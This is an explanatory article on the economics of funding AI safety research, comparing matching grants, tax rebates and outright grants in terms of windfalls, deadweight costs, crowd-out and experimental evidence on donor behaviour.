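# Subsidies for AI safety research: matching grants, tax relief and the problem of windfalls

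## What are windfalls and deadweight costs in a subsidy for AI safety research?

A subsidy for AI safety research is money that a government, a foundation or a wealthy donor spends to get more of that research than companies and ordinary donors would fund by themselves. The funder can buy the research outright, or it can cover part of what others spend, by topping up gifts to a research charity or by cutting the tax of a company that runs a safety team. When the funder covers part of what others spend, some of the money rewards gifts and spending that would have happened anyway. That portion is the windfall, and whether a subsidy is worth having depends a good deal on how large the windfall is and who pays for it.

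AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses this scope and divides the work into four areas: judging how dangerous a system is, building systems that do what their designers meant, monitoring and controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. It also finds that investment in AI's capabilities still outpaces investment in safety, and calls for more public and private money for safety research.

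### Why funders pay for too little of it

Much AI safety research is a public good in the economist's sense. Once someone publishes a better way to test a model for dangerous abilities, any number of laboratories can use it without using it up, and the people who paid for it cannot easily exclude others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, trace the shortage of safety research to this. A company bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit, so each company, state or institute has a reason to free ride, that is, to wait for the others to pay.

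Suppose a new testing method costs $4 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten laboratories. Together they would gain $10 million, so it is worth developing. But a laboratory that counts only its own benefit would not spend $4 million to gain $1 million, so none of the ten develops it. If one of them stood to gain $5 million, it would pay for the method itself and the rest would get it free. Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers might sometimes gain enough from AI safety to pay for it alone, though they add that uncoordinated decisions by rival powers could feed a race and undo some of the good.

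Free riding is only one reason safety research is underfunded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a company that does not bear these harms has too little reason to fund research that would reduce them. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Charity alone does not fill the gap. Schizer (2009), in *Subsidizing Charitable Contributions*, points out that a gift to a public cause also benefits people who value the cause but gave nothing. Donors who ignore this benefit give too little.

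Companies spend some money on safety without a subsidy, and windfalls arise when a subsidy pays for that spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over its fee. The businesses add safety training of their own and compete for customers. In the model, competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider's safety work benefits all the businesses, but the provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of what they gain.

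Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects a wider gap for catastrophes. Fixing a fault that annoys customers wins business, but research on rare disasters brings no dependable advantage over competitors. Exploratory work also has high upfront costs, and its results benefit everyone else. Trout's evidence of actual neglect is thinner than the theory: press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. It is fairly clear that there is a shortfall, but expert opinion doesn't measure its size.

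### Grants, matches and tax relief

A funder who wants more of the research can pay for it in three ways.

With an outright grant, the funder picks a project and pays for it. Such grants are the standard remedy for research whose benefits spill over to others, and Trout regards public grants as essential for AI safety research.

With a match, the funder pays the recipient in proportion to what a donor gives. A 1:1 match adds one dollar per dollar given. The United States government already runs some matching programs. The National Endowment for the Humanities adds a dollar for each private dollar on many of its projects, and the Office of Refugee Resettlement adds two (McClelland 2024, *Encouraging Charitable Giving*).

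With tax relief, the state returns part of the money through the tax bill, either to a donor or to a company that does its own research. A payment back to a donor is called a rebate. It can be a tax deduction, which lowers taxable income, or a tax credit, which lowers the tax itself. A deduction is therefore worth more to someone with a higher tax rate. By McClelland's figures for 2023, an unmarried American who claimed the deduction paid 63 cents for each dollar given at the top federal rate of 37 per cent, and 90 cents at the lowest rate of 10 per cent. Someone who owed no tax, or who took the standard deduction instead of itemising, paid the full dollar. Fewer than one taxpayer in ten itemised in 2020, but a match can also reach donors who get no deduction for their gifts.

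Schizer gives three reasons for a funder to subsidise donors instead of giving the money directly. A subsidy counters free riding, lets people back causes that a majority would neglect, and recruits donors to watch how charities spend the money. But the funder gives up control, because donors choose the goal as well as the means, and rich donors have the most say. That will be a serious drawback for a foundation with strong views on which safety research is promising.

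### Why a 1:1 match equals a 50 per cent rebate

Matches and rebates look different to donors, but a 1:1 match and a 50 per cent rebate cost the donor the same amount. If a donor wants an AI safety charity to receive $100, they can give $50 and have it matched, or give $100 and get $50 back.

| | 1:1 match | 50% rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Donor hands over | $50 | $100 |
| Match paid to the charity | $50 | none |
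| Rebate paid to the donor | none | $50 |
| Charity receives | $100 | $100 |
| Final cost to the donor | $50 | $50 |

In both cases, the donor pays 50 cents for each additional dollar the charity receives. This is called the price of giving, and without a subsidy it is one dollar.

The general rule takes two steps. Write *r* for the rebate rate and *m* for the match rate. Under a rebate, a dollar that reaches the charity costs the donor 1 − *r*. Under a match, each dollar from the donor puts 1 + *m* dollars in the charity's account, so a dollar received costs 1/(1 + *m*). The two prices are equal when

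*m* = *r*/(1 − *r*).

*Rebates Versus Matching* (Eckel and Grossman, 2003) used this rule to pair equivalent subsidies in an experiment: a 20 per cent rebate with a 25 per cent match, 25 with 33, and 50 with 100. The match rate is always the larger number because it is a percentage of the donor's own money, while the rebate rate is a percentage of everything the charity gets. The gap widens quickly as the rates rise. McClelland puts the match that equals a 10 per cent deduction at 11.1 per cent, and the match that equals a 37 per cent deduction at 58.7 per cent. By the same rule, the two-for-one refugee match is worth a rebate of about 67 per cent. A 30 per cent match is less generous than a 30 per cent tax credit, since it is worth a credit of only 23 per cent.

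A donor who cared only about prices would send the charity the same total under either form. Experiments can test whether real donors behave that way.

### Windfall, additionality and the two deadweights

Suppose a donor would give $100 to a safety charity without a subsidy. The government introduces a 50 per cent rebate, and the donor raises the gift to $130. The treasury pays $65, of which $50 is a windfall because it subsidises the $100 the donor would have given anyway. The other $15 subsidises the extra $30, which the donor gives only because of the rebate. Gifts, spending or research that happen only because of a subsidy are called additionality. A 1:1 match that left the charity with the same $130 would divide the cost in the same way, with $65 from the donor and $65 from the match. How much a subsidy adds for each dollar it costs depends on how strongly donors respond to the price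 of giving.

The treasury's $65 has to come from somewhere, and taxes do harm beyond the money they collect. People work a little less, or arrange their affairs to avoid the tax, and the economy loses output that nobody receives as revenue. That loss is the deadweight cost. If raising one more dollar destroys 30 cents' worth of output, then the marginal cost of public funds is $1.30: the dollar itself plus its deadweight cost. (The 30 cents is an illustration. The true figure depends on the tax and the country.)

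"Deadweight" has a second meaning. British official evaluations normally use it to mean a windfall, so 60 per cent deadweight means that 60 per cent of the supported activity would have gone ahead without the money. An economist who reports a deadweight cost of 30 per cent means that each pound of tax costs the economy another 30 pence. The two figures are unrelated, and a scheme can easily do well on one and badly on the other. If a study uses the word alone, it is worth checking which meaning is intended before borrowing the figure.

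*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses "windfall" in a different sense. It analyses a "windfall clause", a pledge by AI companies to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes.

### What exactly would have happened anyway?

Whether a subsidy payment is a windfall depends on what would have happened without the subsidy. For AI safety research, three separate things might have happened, and people often conflate them.

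One kind of windfall arises when a subsidy matches a gift the donor would have made anyway. Say an engineer sends $1,000 to the same safety laboratory every December. If a foundation matches gifts this year and the engineer sends $1,000 as usual, the laboratory gains another $1,000 from the foundation, but the match has not increased the engineer's gift.

A matching funder's payment can also be a windfall. Suppose the foundation had already decided to give the laboratory $500,000. It announces the money as a match, donors give enough to trigger $300,000 of it, and the foundation quietly hands over the rest later. The laboratory would have received the $500,000 whatever the donors did. Donors who gave because they thought it would increase the foundation's payment were mistaken, even if the appeal did bring in some new gifts.

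A subsidy can also pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present invented claims as fact. Trout has no doubt that AI companies already put considerable effort into fixing this, because unreliability keeps their products out of cautious industries such as finance, and the company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. A charity could raise entirely new gifts for work on hallucinations, matched by a funder who would otherwise have kept the money, and still produce only what a company would have produced for itself. Trout notes that safety spending is difficult to separate from spending on a better product, and Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures also advance a system's capabilities.

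The answers can also differ in the other direction. The engineer would have given the usual $1,000 anyway, but the money might pay for a study of an unlikely but catastrophic risk that no company would fund. That study would not exist without the gift.

The gift, the funder's payment and the research each call for different evidence. One can study the gift by comparing donors who saw a match offer with donors who did not. Studying the funder's payment requires finding out what happens to money that donors leave unclaimed. The research is the hardest to assess because it requires judging what companies and other funders would have done over the next few years. Most available figures on windfalls concern money. A low windfall on gifts or spending is a good sign for the subsidy, but it does not show whether the world got any extra safety research.

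### What a windfall costs a government and a foundation

If a subsidy paid through tax relief produces a windfall of $1 million, taxpayers are $1 million poorer and the donors or companies are $1 million richer. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, treats subsidies of this kind as transfers, which do not in themselves leave society better or worse off. The social cost is mainly the deadweight cost of the tax, which is $300,000 at the illustrative rate of 30 cents per dollar.

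A windfall is mainly a transfer, but it matters who receives it, and the British manual requires officials to show this. In the United States, taxpayers with incomes above $500,000 made 56 per cent of the contributions that people deducted in 2020, by McClelland's count, so a windfall on the charitable deduction goes largely to the rich. It also matters where the recipients live. The manual counts only costs and benefits to UK residents, so a British windfall that goes to an AI company's foreign shareholders counts entirely as a loss. Many of the likely recipients are foreign-owned.

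Unlike a government, a foundation raises no taxes, so it causes no deadweight cost, but its budget is fixed. A windfall of $1 million is $1 million that it cannot spend on its next-best project. The donors' gain does not offset this loss, because the foundation does not exist to make donors richer. On a $1 million windfall, the government therefore loses $300,000, while the foundation may lose the full $1 million.

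The loss may also be smaller. When donors give what they would have given anyway, a match still delivers the foundation's money to the charity, so it works as a plain grant. The foundation loses only the difference between what that charity does with the money and what the next-best project would have done, which is close to nothing if the charity was the foundation's own first choice. The loss is greater when a donor who wants the charity to have $100 notices the match and gives only $50. The charity still gets $100, and the foundation has in effect paid $50 to the donor.

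Some parts of government also spend from fixed budgets. The UK government tells its officials to leave the cost of raising public funds out of most appraisals, because ministers set departmental budgets beforehand and most proposals draw on those budgets. When a research agency funds a match from a fixed budget, every windfall leaves less money for other projects, as it does at a foundation. An uncapped tax credit has no fixed budget, so taxpayers in general pay for its windfalls.

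## When does a subsidy bring in more than it costs?

The donor in the earlier example gives a safety charity $100 without a subsidy and $130 with a 50 per cent rebate. The treasury pays $65 and the charity gains $30, or 46 cents for each dollar of subsidy. An outright grant of $65 would have brought the charity more, unless other donors had cut their gifts by more than $35 in response. If the rebate had led the donor to give $200, the charity would have gained $100 at a cost to the treasury of $100. With any gift above $200, the charity would have gained more than the treasury paid.

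To judge a subsidy, we first need to know how strongly donors respond to the price of giving. We also need to know what the same money would have done as a grant, and whether to count the money donors keep as a benefit.

### What a dollar of subsidy adds

Economists measure donors' response by the price elasticity, the percentage change in giving for a one per cent change in the price. Write *ε* for its size and *r* for the share of giving that the subsidy pays, so that the price of giving is 1 − *r*. If the elasticity is the same at every price, a charity that would receive *G*₀ without a subsidy receives

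*G* = *G*₀(1 − *r*)^(−*ε*).

The subsidy costs *rG*, because the funder pays the share *r* of everything the charity gets. Of that, *rG*₀ goes on giving that would have happened anyway. Dividing one by the other gives

windfall share = *G*₀/*G* = (1 − *r*)^*ε*.

The subsidy adds *G* − *G*₀ to the charity's income. Dividing this by the cost gives

giving added per subsidy dollar = [1 − (1 − *r*)^*ε*]/*r*.

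The donor who went from $100 to $130 has an elasticity of about 0.38. The formulas also work for a match, with *r* = *m*/(1 + *m*), so the table below applies to both a 50 per cent rebate and a 1:1 match.

| Price elasticity | Charity receives (was $100) | Subsidy costs | Windfall share | Giving added per subsidy dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $141 | $71 | 71% | $0.59 |
| 1 | $200 | $100 | 50% | $1.00 |
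| 2 | $400 | $200 | 25% | $1.50 |

At an elasticity of one, the subsidy breaks even although half of it is windfall. The first $50 subsidises $100 that the donor would have given anyway, so it adds nothing. The other $50 subsidises a second $100, and the donor pays the rest of it. In total, $100 of public money has brought in an extra $100.

A subsidy at rate *r* breaks even when the windfall share is 1 − *r*. A 20 per cent rebate breaks even with a windfall share of 80 per cent, but a 50 per cent rebate with the same windfall share adds only 40 cents of spending per dollar of subsidy. A windfall share is therefore hard to interpret without the subsidy rate.

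The windfall share also depends on which gifts one counts. If only the engineer's own gift counts, a 1:1 match is all windfall for the engineer who sends $1,000 every December regardless. The formula uses the total received, which has doubled, so it puts the windfall share at 50 per cent. The giving added per subsidy dollar is $1 on either count, so it is the safer figure to compare across schemes.

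### The unit-elasticity rule

When the elasticity is exactly one, the charity gains as much as the subsidy costs, whatever the subsidy rate. It gains more than that cost when the elasticity is higher and less when it is lower. Economists have often used this unit-elasticity rule to judge tax relief for charitable gifts.

Whatever a charity gains must come either from the subsidy or from donors spending more of their own money. A donor who gives $50 a month with or without a match has an elasticity of one, because the charity gains exactly what the match pays. A donor who wants the charity to have $100, and pays whatever the subsidy doesn't cover, has an elasticity of zero. It is quite hard for a subsidy to bring in more than it costs, because it has to get people to spend more of their own money on the charity than they did at full price.

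A government that already has a subsidy and wonders whether to raise it needs a slightly different figure, the giving that the next dollar would add. Raising *r* a little raises giving by *εG*/(1 − *r*) per unit of *r*, and raises the cost by *G* plus *r* times that increase. The ratio of the two is

*ε*/(1 − *r* + *rε*).

With a 50 per cent subsidy and an elasticity of 2, the next dollar of subsidy adds $1.33, less than the average of $1.50. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds 67 cents, more than the average of 59 cents. The next dollar still adds more than a dollar only if the elasticity is above one. Published estimates for charitable giving fall both above and below one.

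The rule compares only the charity's income with the treasury's spending, so it can't show whether a subsidy is a good idea. A subsidy for useless research passes if donors are keen enough, while one that adds only 59 cents per dollar fails even if the research is worth ten times its cost. The rule also counts a windfall as a loss, although donors still have the money. And it implicitly compares the subsidy with a grant that displaces nobody else's giving, which may overstate how much grants add.

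### Subsidy or grant?

An outright grant can crowd out other giving. If each dollar granted reduces other giving by *c* dollars, that dollar adds 1 − *c* dollars in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 50 per cent rebate adds 59 cents per dollar of subsidy, so it adds more than a grant only if crowd-out is above 41 cents per dollar.

Scharf (2010) works through an example in *Public Funding of Charities and Competitive Charity Selection*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR). A charity receives $500 in private gifts and $500 in government grants. The elasticity is 0.5, crowd-out is 0.25, and there is no subsidy yet. The government then moves $1 from the grants to a subsidy for gifts.

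1. The charity loses $1 of grant.
2. Donors who had been holding back because of that dollar give 25 cents more.
3. A subsidy of $1 on $500 of gifts lowers the price of giving by 0.2 per cent, which raises gifts by 0.1 per cent, or 50 cents.

The charity is about 25 cents worse off. (Scharf's footnote gives this as a 1 per cent subsidy, which looks like a slip, but the 50 cents is right.) For small changes, the gain from moving a dollar is *ε* − (1 − *c*), so with crowd-out of 0.25 the charity gains from the switch once the elasticity exceeds 0.75. If crowd-out were 0.6, the top of the range Scharf cites, an elasticity of 0.5 would be enough, and the charity would gain 10 cents.

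Scharf still sees a possible case for tax relief, because the calculation counts what charities receive and not what they do with it. In the model, charities differ in how likely they are to succeed, and funders cannot tell in advance which ones are good. After a failure, a private donor can give to a different charity the next year. A government finds it harder to stop funding a charity, because it has to justify its decisions with evidence that would stand up in public. Charities care about the cause but are biased towards their own work, and a weak charity that expects donors to leave may decide not to operate. Moving public money from grants to tax relief for donors could therefore raise the quality of charities enough to make up for lower total funding.

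This argument depends on donors noticing failure, which is plausible for a soup kitchen. But in AI safety research, a method can look promising for years before anyone learns whether it works on the systems it was meant for. A donor who can't tell a failed project from an unlucky one has no advantage over a grants officer.

### Why a grant might add nothing

In the early 1980s the economist Peter Warr showed theoretically that, under certain assumptions, crowd-out is complete.

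Suppose ten people each give $100 to a safety laboratory. They care about how much research gets done and how much money they have left to spend, but not about whose money pays for the research. The government now taxes each of them $20 and gives the laboratory the $200. If the other nine each cut their gift to $80, the tenth faces the same choices as before the tax, because any given total for the laboratory still costs that donor the same amount. Giving $100 was the best choice then, so giving $80 on top of the tax is the best choice now. The same reasoning applies to all ten, so the laboratory still gets $1,000, made up of $800 in gifts and $200 from the government.

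The same logic applies when the government moves income from one donor to another. The donor who gains income gives more, the one who loses it gives less, and the two changes cancel. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved a general version in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2019), a review of this neutrality theorem and its descendants, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles stress that the redistribution must be among people who already give, and that all of them must still give afterwards. A donor who was giving $100 can't undo a $150 tax by giving less, because a gift can't fall below zero.

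The exact result does not carry over to public grants for AI safety research, because these draw on millions of taxpayers who have never given to a laboratory. Donors who cared only about the field's total funding would still cut back a good deal, since the field would have more money. But once a grant is larger than everything donors were giving, they have nothing left to cut, and further public money adds to the total.

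When public money displaces private money dollar for dollar (complete crowd-out), a grant adds nothing to total funding, so a subsidy does better if it adds anything at all. Roberts (1987) found in *Financing Public Goods* that subsidising donors is always more efficient than direct taxation in this case. The advantage may be small, though, because according to Roberts (1992), in *Government Subsidies to Private Spending on Public Goods*, it is significant only when there are extremely few donors.

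### When a match really changes the price

The usual explanation for why donors can't undo a subsidy, as they could the $20 tax, is that a match or rebate changes the price of giving and the tax did not. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, found that this explanation holds only for some sources of the subsidy money.

In one version of Andreoni and Bergstrom's model, the government pays a rebate on gifts and raises taxes to pay for it. If ten donors share the tax bill equally and the rebate is 50 per cent, a donor who gives another dollar gets 50 cents back and pays 5 cents more tax, so giving the laboratory a dollar costs the donor only 55 cents. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher rebate always increases total research, provided people want more of both research and private consumption as they get richer.

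In another version, the government fixes the taxes in advance and gives the laboratory whatever remains after paying the rebates. A donor who gives another dollar also gets 50 cents back, but those 50 cents come out of the laboratory's grant, so the laboratory gains only the 50 cents that the donor loses. Each extra dollar for the laboratory therefore still costs the donor a dollar, and donors adjust their gifts until they and the laboratory have as much money as they would without the policy (again, as long as nobody's tax exceeds what they used to give).

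A foundation does the same thing if it hands over the unclaimed part of its match anyway. The match seems to cut the price of giving a dollar to 50 cents, but a donor's dollar changes only who pays, so a donor who knows the plan and cares about the total has no more reason to give than before. For these donors, a match avoids the neutrality theorem only if the matching money would otherwise go elsewhere.

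Even in the version where subsidies work, donors could coordinate to undo the policy if they could announce in advance how their gifts will depend on everyone else's. Andreoni and Bergstrom are not very worried by this, because such a game also has outcomes in which the subsidy works, and the government can set rules that prevent these announcements. They still have some doubts about people who play the same game year after year. Those doubts would be more serious in a small field where the main funders know one another's plans.

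Faias and colleagues report a proof that, in this theory, small matching grants make everybody better off when everybody contributes. Each person pays a little towards the others' gifts and gets more research in return.

### Warm glow

Few economists think real donors behave like the ten in the example. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the model, the share of people who give anything shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because almost everyone can leave the giving to others. In reality, large charities have many small donors.

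Most later work adds the assumption that people like to give. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this warm glow and included guilt, sympathy and social pressure among the reasons for giving. A donor who feels warm glow does not regard paying $20 in tax as a substitute for giving $20, even if the laboratory gets the same money. When the government taxes the donor to fund a grant, the donor therefore cuts back by less than the tax, so crowd-out is incomplete. A subsidy can raise giving because it makes something the donor enjoys cheaper.

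Warm glow weakens the case for subsidies because grants now add something to total funding, which makes them harder to beat. It also strengthens the case, because giving now responds to price much as an ordinary purchase does, which is what the formulas at the start assume. The theory allows almost any values of *ε* and *c*, so they have to be measured. Even in a laboratory experiment designed to match the pure model as closely as possible, crowd-out stayed below 70 per cent.

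### Saez's condition for the best subsidy

A government that cares about welfare needs more than the elasticity. Saez (2003), in *The Optimal Treatment of Tax Expenditures*, derives the best subsidy for a government that can tax earnings, subsidise gifts and pay for the same good directly. With Saez's tax on gifts turned round into a subsidy, the condition is

*r* = *e* − (1 − *b*)/*ρ*.

The external benefit, *e*, is what another dollar of the good is worth to society, measured in public revenue. If it were the only term, the rule would be to subsidise each gift by the amount it benefits others.

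The second term is a reason to set a lower subsidy rate. The price response, *ρ*, equals the elasticity, *ε*, divided by 1 − *r*. If a one-cent cut in the price of giving raises gifts by 2 per cent, *ρ* is 2. The less donors respond, the more of the subsidy is windfall and the lower the best rate.

The loss from a windfall depends on *b*, the value the government puts on another dollar in donors' hands compared with a dollar of revenue. If *b* is one, the government values the two equally and the second term is zero. If donors are mostly rich and the government wants to help the poor, *b* is low and each windfall is a loss.

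Crowd-out enters when the government also buys the good directly. It will then pay for grants up to the point where the last dollar is just worth spending, and this settles *e*. The more grants crowd out, the more public money it takes to add a dollar of the good, and the more useful private gifts become. Saez's condition then turns into a test of whether to raise the subsidy. Raise it as long as

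*ε* > (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*).

The simpler rules are special cases of this one. If there is no crowd-out and the government puts no weight on donors' welfare, the threshold is one, which is the unit-elasticity rule. Crowd-out of 0.25 lowers the threshold to 0.75, the break-even point in Scharf's example, and complete crowd-out lowers it to zero. With crowd-out of 0.25, the threshold would fall further, to 0.375, if the government also valued a donor's dollar at half a dollar of revenue.

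Saez also ran simulations with American tax data, and the best subsidy varied widely. It is 40 per cent in the basic case, which assumes that the elasticity is one, that there is no crowd-out, and that a privately given dollar does as much good as 75 cents of government money.

| Change to the basic case | Best subsidy |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 5% |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 52% |
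| Crowd-out of 25 per cent | 54% |
| A private dollar is worth 50 cents of government money | 15% |
| A private dollar is worth as much as government money | 65% |

The value of a private dollar matters as much as the elasticity, but Saez calls this value impossible to measure explicitly. In AI safety research, it could be low if donors pay for work that companies would have done for their own reasons, or high if donors back odd ideas that no committee would approve.

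The version with crowd-out assumes that the government already spends the right amount on grants. If it spends far too little on safety research, *e*, the value of another dollar of that research, is higher than the condition implies. The original formula then applies, and the best subsidy is larger. But that formula requires an estimate of *e*, and there is no agreed way to make one.

### Windfalls as money in someone's pocket

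*Mandatory or Voluntary?* (Zanoutene, 2024), a working paper from the THEMA research centre at CY Cergy Paris Université, avoids this problem by holding the amount of the good fixed. The government raises the subsidy for gifts and cuts its own grant by exactly as much as gifts increase. The amount of research stays the same, so nobody has to value it, only decide who should pay for it.

Suppose donors give a laboratory $100, the government gives it another $100, and the elasticity is 0.5. The government then introduces a 10 per cent rebate. Gifts rise to about $105.40, the rebate costs about $10.50, and the government trims its grant by $5.40. The treasury is about $5 worse off, but the donors are about $10 better off, mostly because they get 10 per cent back on money they were giving anyway. If a dollar counts equally whoever has it, the switch is an improvement, even though it fails the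 unit-elasticity rule.

Zanoutene finds that a government with no redistributive aims should prefer tax incentives to grants whenever the subsidy increases giving at all. The extra subsidy on existing gifts is a transfer to donors, so it cancels out, and each new dollar of gifts saves a dollar of grants for less than a dollar in subsidy. A government that cares only about the worst off, who in this example give nothing to the cause, should prefer grants on the same figures. It places no value on the donors' $10, and the treasury has lost $5 that could have gone to the poor. It should switch to tax incentives only if the elasticity is above one, because only then does the treasury save money. The old unit-elasticity rule is therefore right for a government with a very strong preference for the poor, though most people who use the rule probably don't think of it that way.

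These thresholds assume that every dollar given reaches the cause. If a tenth of gifts is spent on fundraising and the subsidy is 50 per cent, the required elasticity rises by a quarter. They also assume that donors do not fund their new gifts by giving less to other causes. A special credit for AI safety research could easily draw money away from, say, global health.

Zanoutene has a stronger result for causes to which people with the same disposable income would give the same amount. For any such cause, replacing grants with tax incentives can make everyone better off if no money is lost. AI safety fits the equal-giving condition poorly, because how much a person gives to it presumably depends much more on their beliefs about AI than on their income.

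One may also doubt whether warm glow, the donor's pleasure in giving, should count as a benefit at all. These models include it in social welfare, which implies that a government able to raise money without harming the economy should make giving almost free so that people could enjoy more of it. Saez thinks this result is unrealistic because the glow might well fade once people noticed that the government was creating it.

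### Adding the cost of raising the money

The table below compares a 50 per cent rebate with outright grants, using the illustrative $1.30 marginal cost of public funds. The last column subtracts what donors gain from the rebate, counted at full value.

| | Added per public dollar | Cost to taxpayers per dollar added | Same, less donors' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate, elasticity 0.5 | $0.59 | $2.22 | $0.81 |
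| Rebate, elasticity 1 | $1.00 | $1.30 | $0.61 |
| Rebate, elasticity 2 | $1.50 | $0.87 | $0.53 |
| Grant, no crowd-out | $1.00 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Grant, crowd-out 0.25 | $0.75 | $1.73 | $1.73 |

In the first row, donors who would have given $100 give $141, and the rebate costs $71. Donors save $50 on their original gifts. They also gain about $9 on the extra $41, because they pay half price for giving they value at between half and full price. Taxpayers lose $92 and donors gain $59, so the extra $41 of research has a net cost of $33.

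If only the loss to taxpayers counts, the marginal cost of public funds does not affect how the subsidies rank, because it raises the cost of grants and rebates in the same proportion. A rebate with an elasticity of 0.5 comes last whether the marginal cost is $1.00 or $1.30. However, it helps determine whether a grant or rebate is worthwhile. At $1.30, safety research must be worth at least $2.22 per dollar spent on it to justify that rebate to taxpayers who place no value on the donors' gain.

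Counting donors' gains can change the ranking. A rebate with an elasticity below one needs more tax revenue than a grant to add the same research, so a higher cost of public funds adds more to the cost of the rebate, while the donors' gain stays the same. A rebate beats a grant without crowd-out as long as the marginal cost of public funds is below 1/(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the elasticity. This threshold is $2.00 for an elasticity of 0.5 and $1.25 for an elasticity of 0.2, so at $1.30 the grant is better in the second case. With an elasticity of one or more, the rebate is always better because it needs no more tax revenue than the grant and donors gain as well.

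Comparisons between subsidies are misleading if the extra cost is applied to only one side. This could easily happen in Britain, where officials leave it out of most appraisals. For example, an uncapped tax credit with an elasticity of one ties with a grant without crowd-out when both are costed the same way. If each dollar of the credit is counted as $1.30 and each dollar of the grant as $1.00, the credit looks worse.

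A foundation should use the first column, where a match with an elasticity of 0.5 does worse than both grants. A government that treats windfalls as transfers should use the last column, but only for donors whose welfare it counts. Under the British manual's rules, a windfall to foreign shareholders belongs in the taxpayers' column.

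## Do donors give more under a match than under tax relief of equal value?

A 1:1 match and a 50 per cent rebate put the same price on giving, yet in most experiments donors send a charity more under the match. Economists disagree about how much of that difference would survive outside the experiments, and the answer affects how much of each subsidy is windfall. (Studies usually report price elasticities with a minus sign, since giving rises when the price falls. The break-even value is then −1, and −2 is a stronger response than −1.)

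### The first experiment

Eckel and Grossman tested the two subsidies on students at the University of Texas at Arlington, 168 of whom made usable decisions. Each student picked a charity from a list of ten, then made twelve decisions about how to divide sums of $4 to $10 with it. Some decisions came with a rebate, some with a match and some with no subsidy. A die roll then determined which decision counted. The students took home what they had kept, and the experimenter posted cheques to the charities.

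Charities received more under the match than under the rebate in all five comparisons at an equal price. The difference ranged from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and was largest when the subsidy was most generous. When students had $7.50 to divide and each dollar the charity received cost them 50 cents, the charity received an average of $3.92 per student under the rebate and $7.71 under the match. Eckel and Grossman estimated a price elasticity of −0.34 for rebates and −1.07 for matches.

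Students with $6 and no subsidy gave an average of $2.84. A 25 per cent rebate raised the amount the charity received to $3.05, and the equivalent 33 per cent match raised it to $3.76. The rebate therefore cost 76 cents per student and added 21 cents to what the charity received, while the match cost 94 cents and added 92 cents.

### Donors who write the same cheque

The students handed over about half their money almost regardless of the subsidy. In the $7.50 decision, they handed over 52 per cent under the rebate and 51 per cent under the match. The match doubled that amount for the charity, while the rebate returned part of it to the student.

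A donor who writes the same cheque whatever the subsidy has an elasticity of −1 under a match, because the charity gains exactly the amount of the match. Under a rebate the elasticity is zero, because the donor keeps the windfall and the charity gains nothing. This difference alone is enough to produce a large gap between the two elasticities.

Many donors seem to ignore tax relief when deciding how much to give. Scharf and Smith, in *The price elasticity of charitable giving* (2015), surveyed British taxpayers who had donated through Gift Aid, a scheme that pays tax relief to the charity as a top-up. Many said they would not change their gift if the subsidy changed. The questions were hypothetical, but donors can easily predict that they would not react. When donors ignore tax relief, a top-up still gives extra money to the charity they chose, while a rebate gives the charity nothing extra.

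Eckel and Grossman preferred a different explanation. A rebate looks like a reward for something the donor did alone, whereas a match looks like a joint effort, and people may give more when others are giving too.

### Unequal limits

The students couldn't get as much money to the charity under a rebate as under a match. If a student with $10 gives all of it under a 1:1 match, the charity gets $20. If the student gives all of it under a 50 per cent rebate, the charity gets only $10, and the student has to keep the $5 rebate.

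*Do Matches Really Outperform Rebates?* (Higgs and Uler, 2025) removed this limit by building the subsidies into an income tax. Suppose a participant starts with $20 and faces a 50 per cent tax. Under the match, the participant pays $10 in tax and can give the other $10, which the match doubles. Under the rebate, gifts are tax-free, so the participant can give all $20. The charity can now get up to $20 either way.

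With the old limit, Higgs and Uler's students at the University of Maryland responded to price much as the Texans had, with elasticities of −0.45 for rebates and −1.17 for matches. With equal limits, the elasticities were −0.85 and −0.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the change came from the rebate. At a price of 50 cents, the charity received over 40 per cent more under the rebate than it had with the old limit, while the amount it received under the match hardly changed.

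Only 19 per cent of the students reached the limit, but those well below it gave less too, so statistical corrections for the most generous people can't remove its whole effect. Higgs and Uler suggest, without committing themselves, that people may take the middle of the available range as a guide to what is normal. They ran two more experiments to check that talk of taxes had not caused the change. One used the tax language and the other used the tax itself, but both kept the limit on rebates, and the gap came back in both.

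The table shows the average amount the charity received and how much each subsidy added per dollar it cost. Higgs and Uler's participants each had $8 to divide between themselves and the charity, and each dollar the charity received cost them 50 cents after the subsidy.

| | No subsidy | Rebate | Match | Added per dollar of rebate | Added per dollar of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckel and Grossman, $6 to divide, price 75 cents | $2.84 | $3.05 | $3.76 | $0.28 | $0.98 |
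| Higgs and Uler, rebate limited | $2.37 | $3.48 | $5.44 | $0.64 | $1.13 |
| Higgs and Uler, equal limits | $2.69 | $5.11 | $5.71 | $0.95 | $1.06 |

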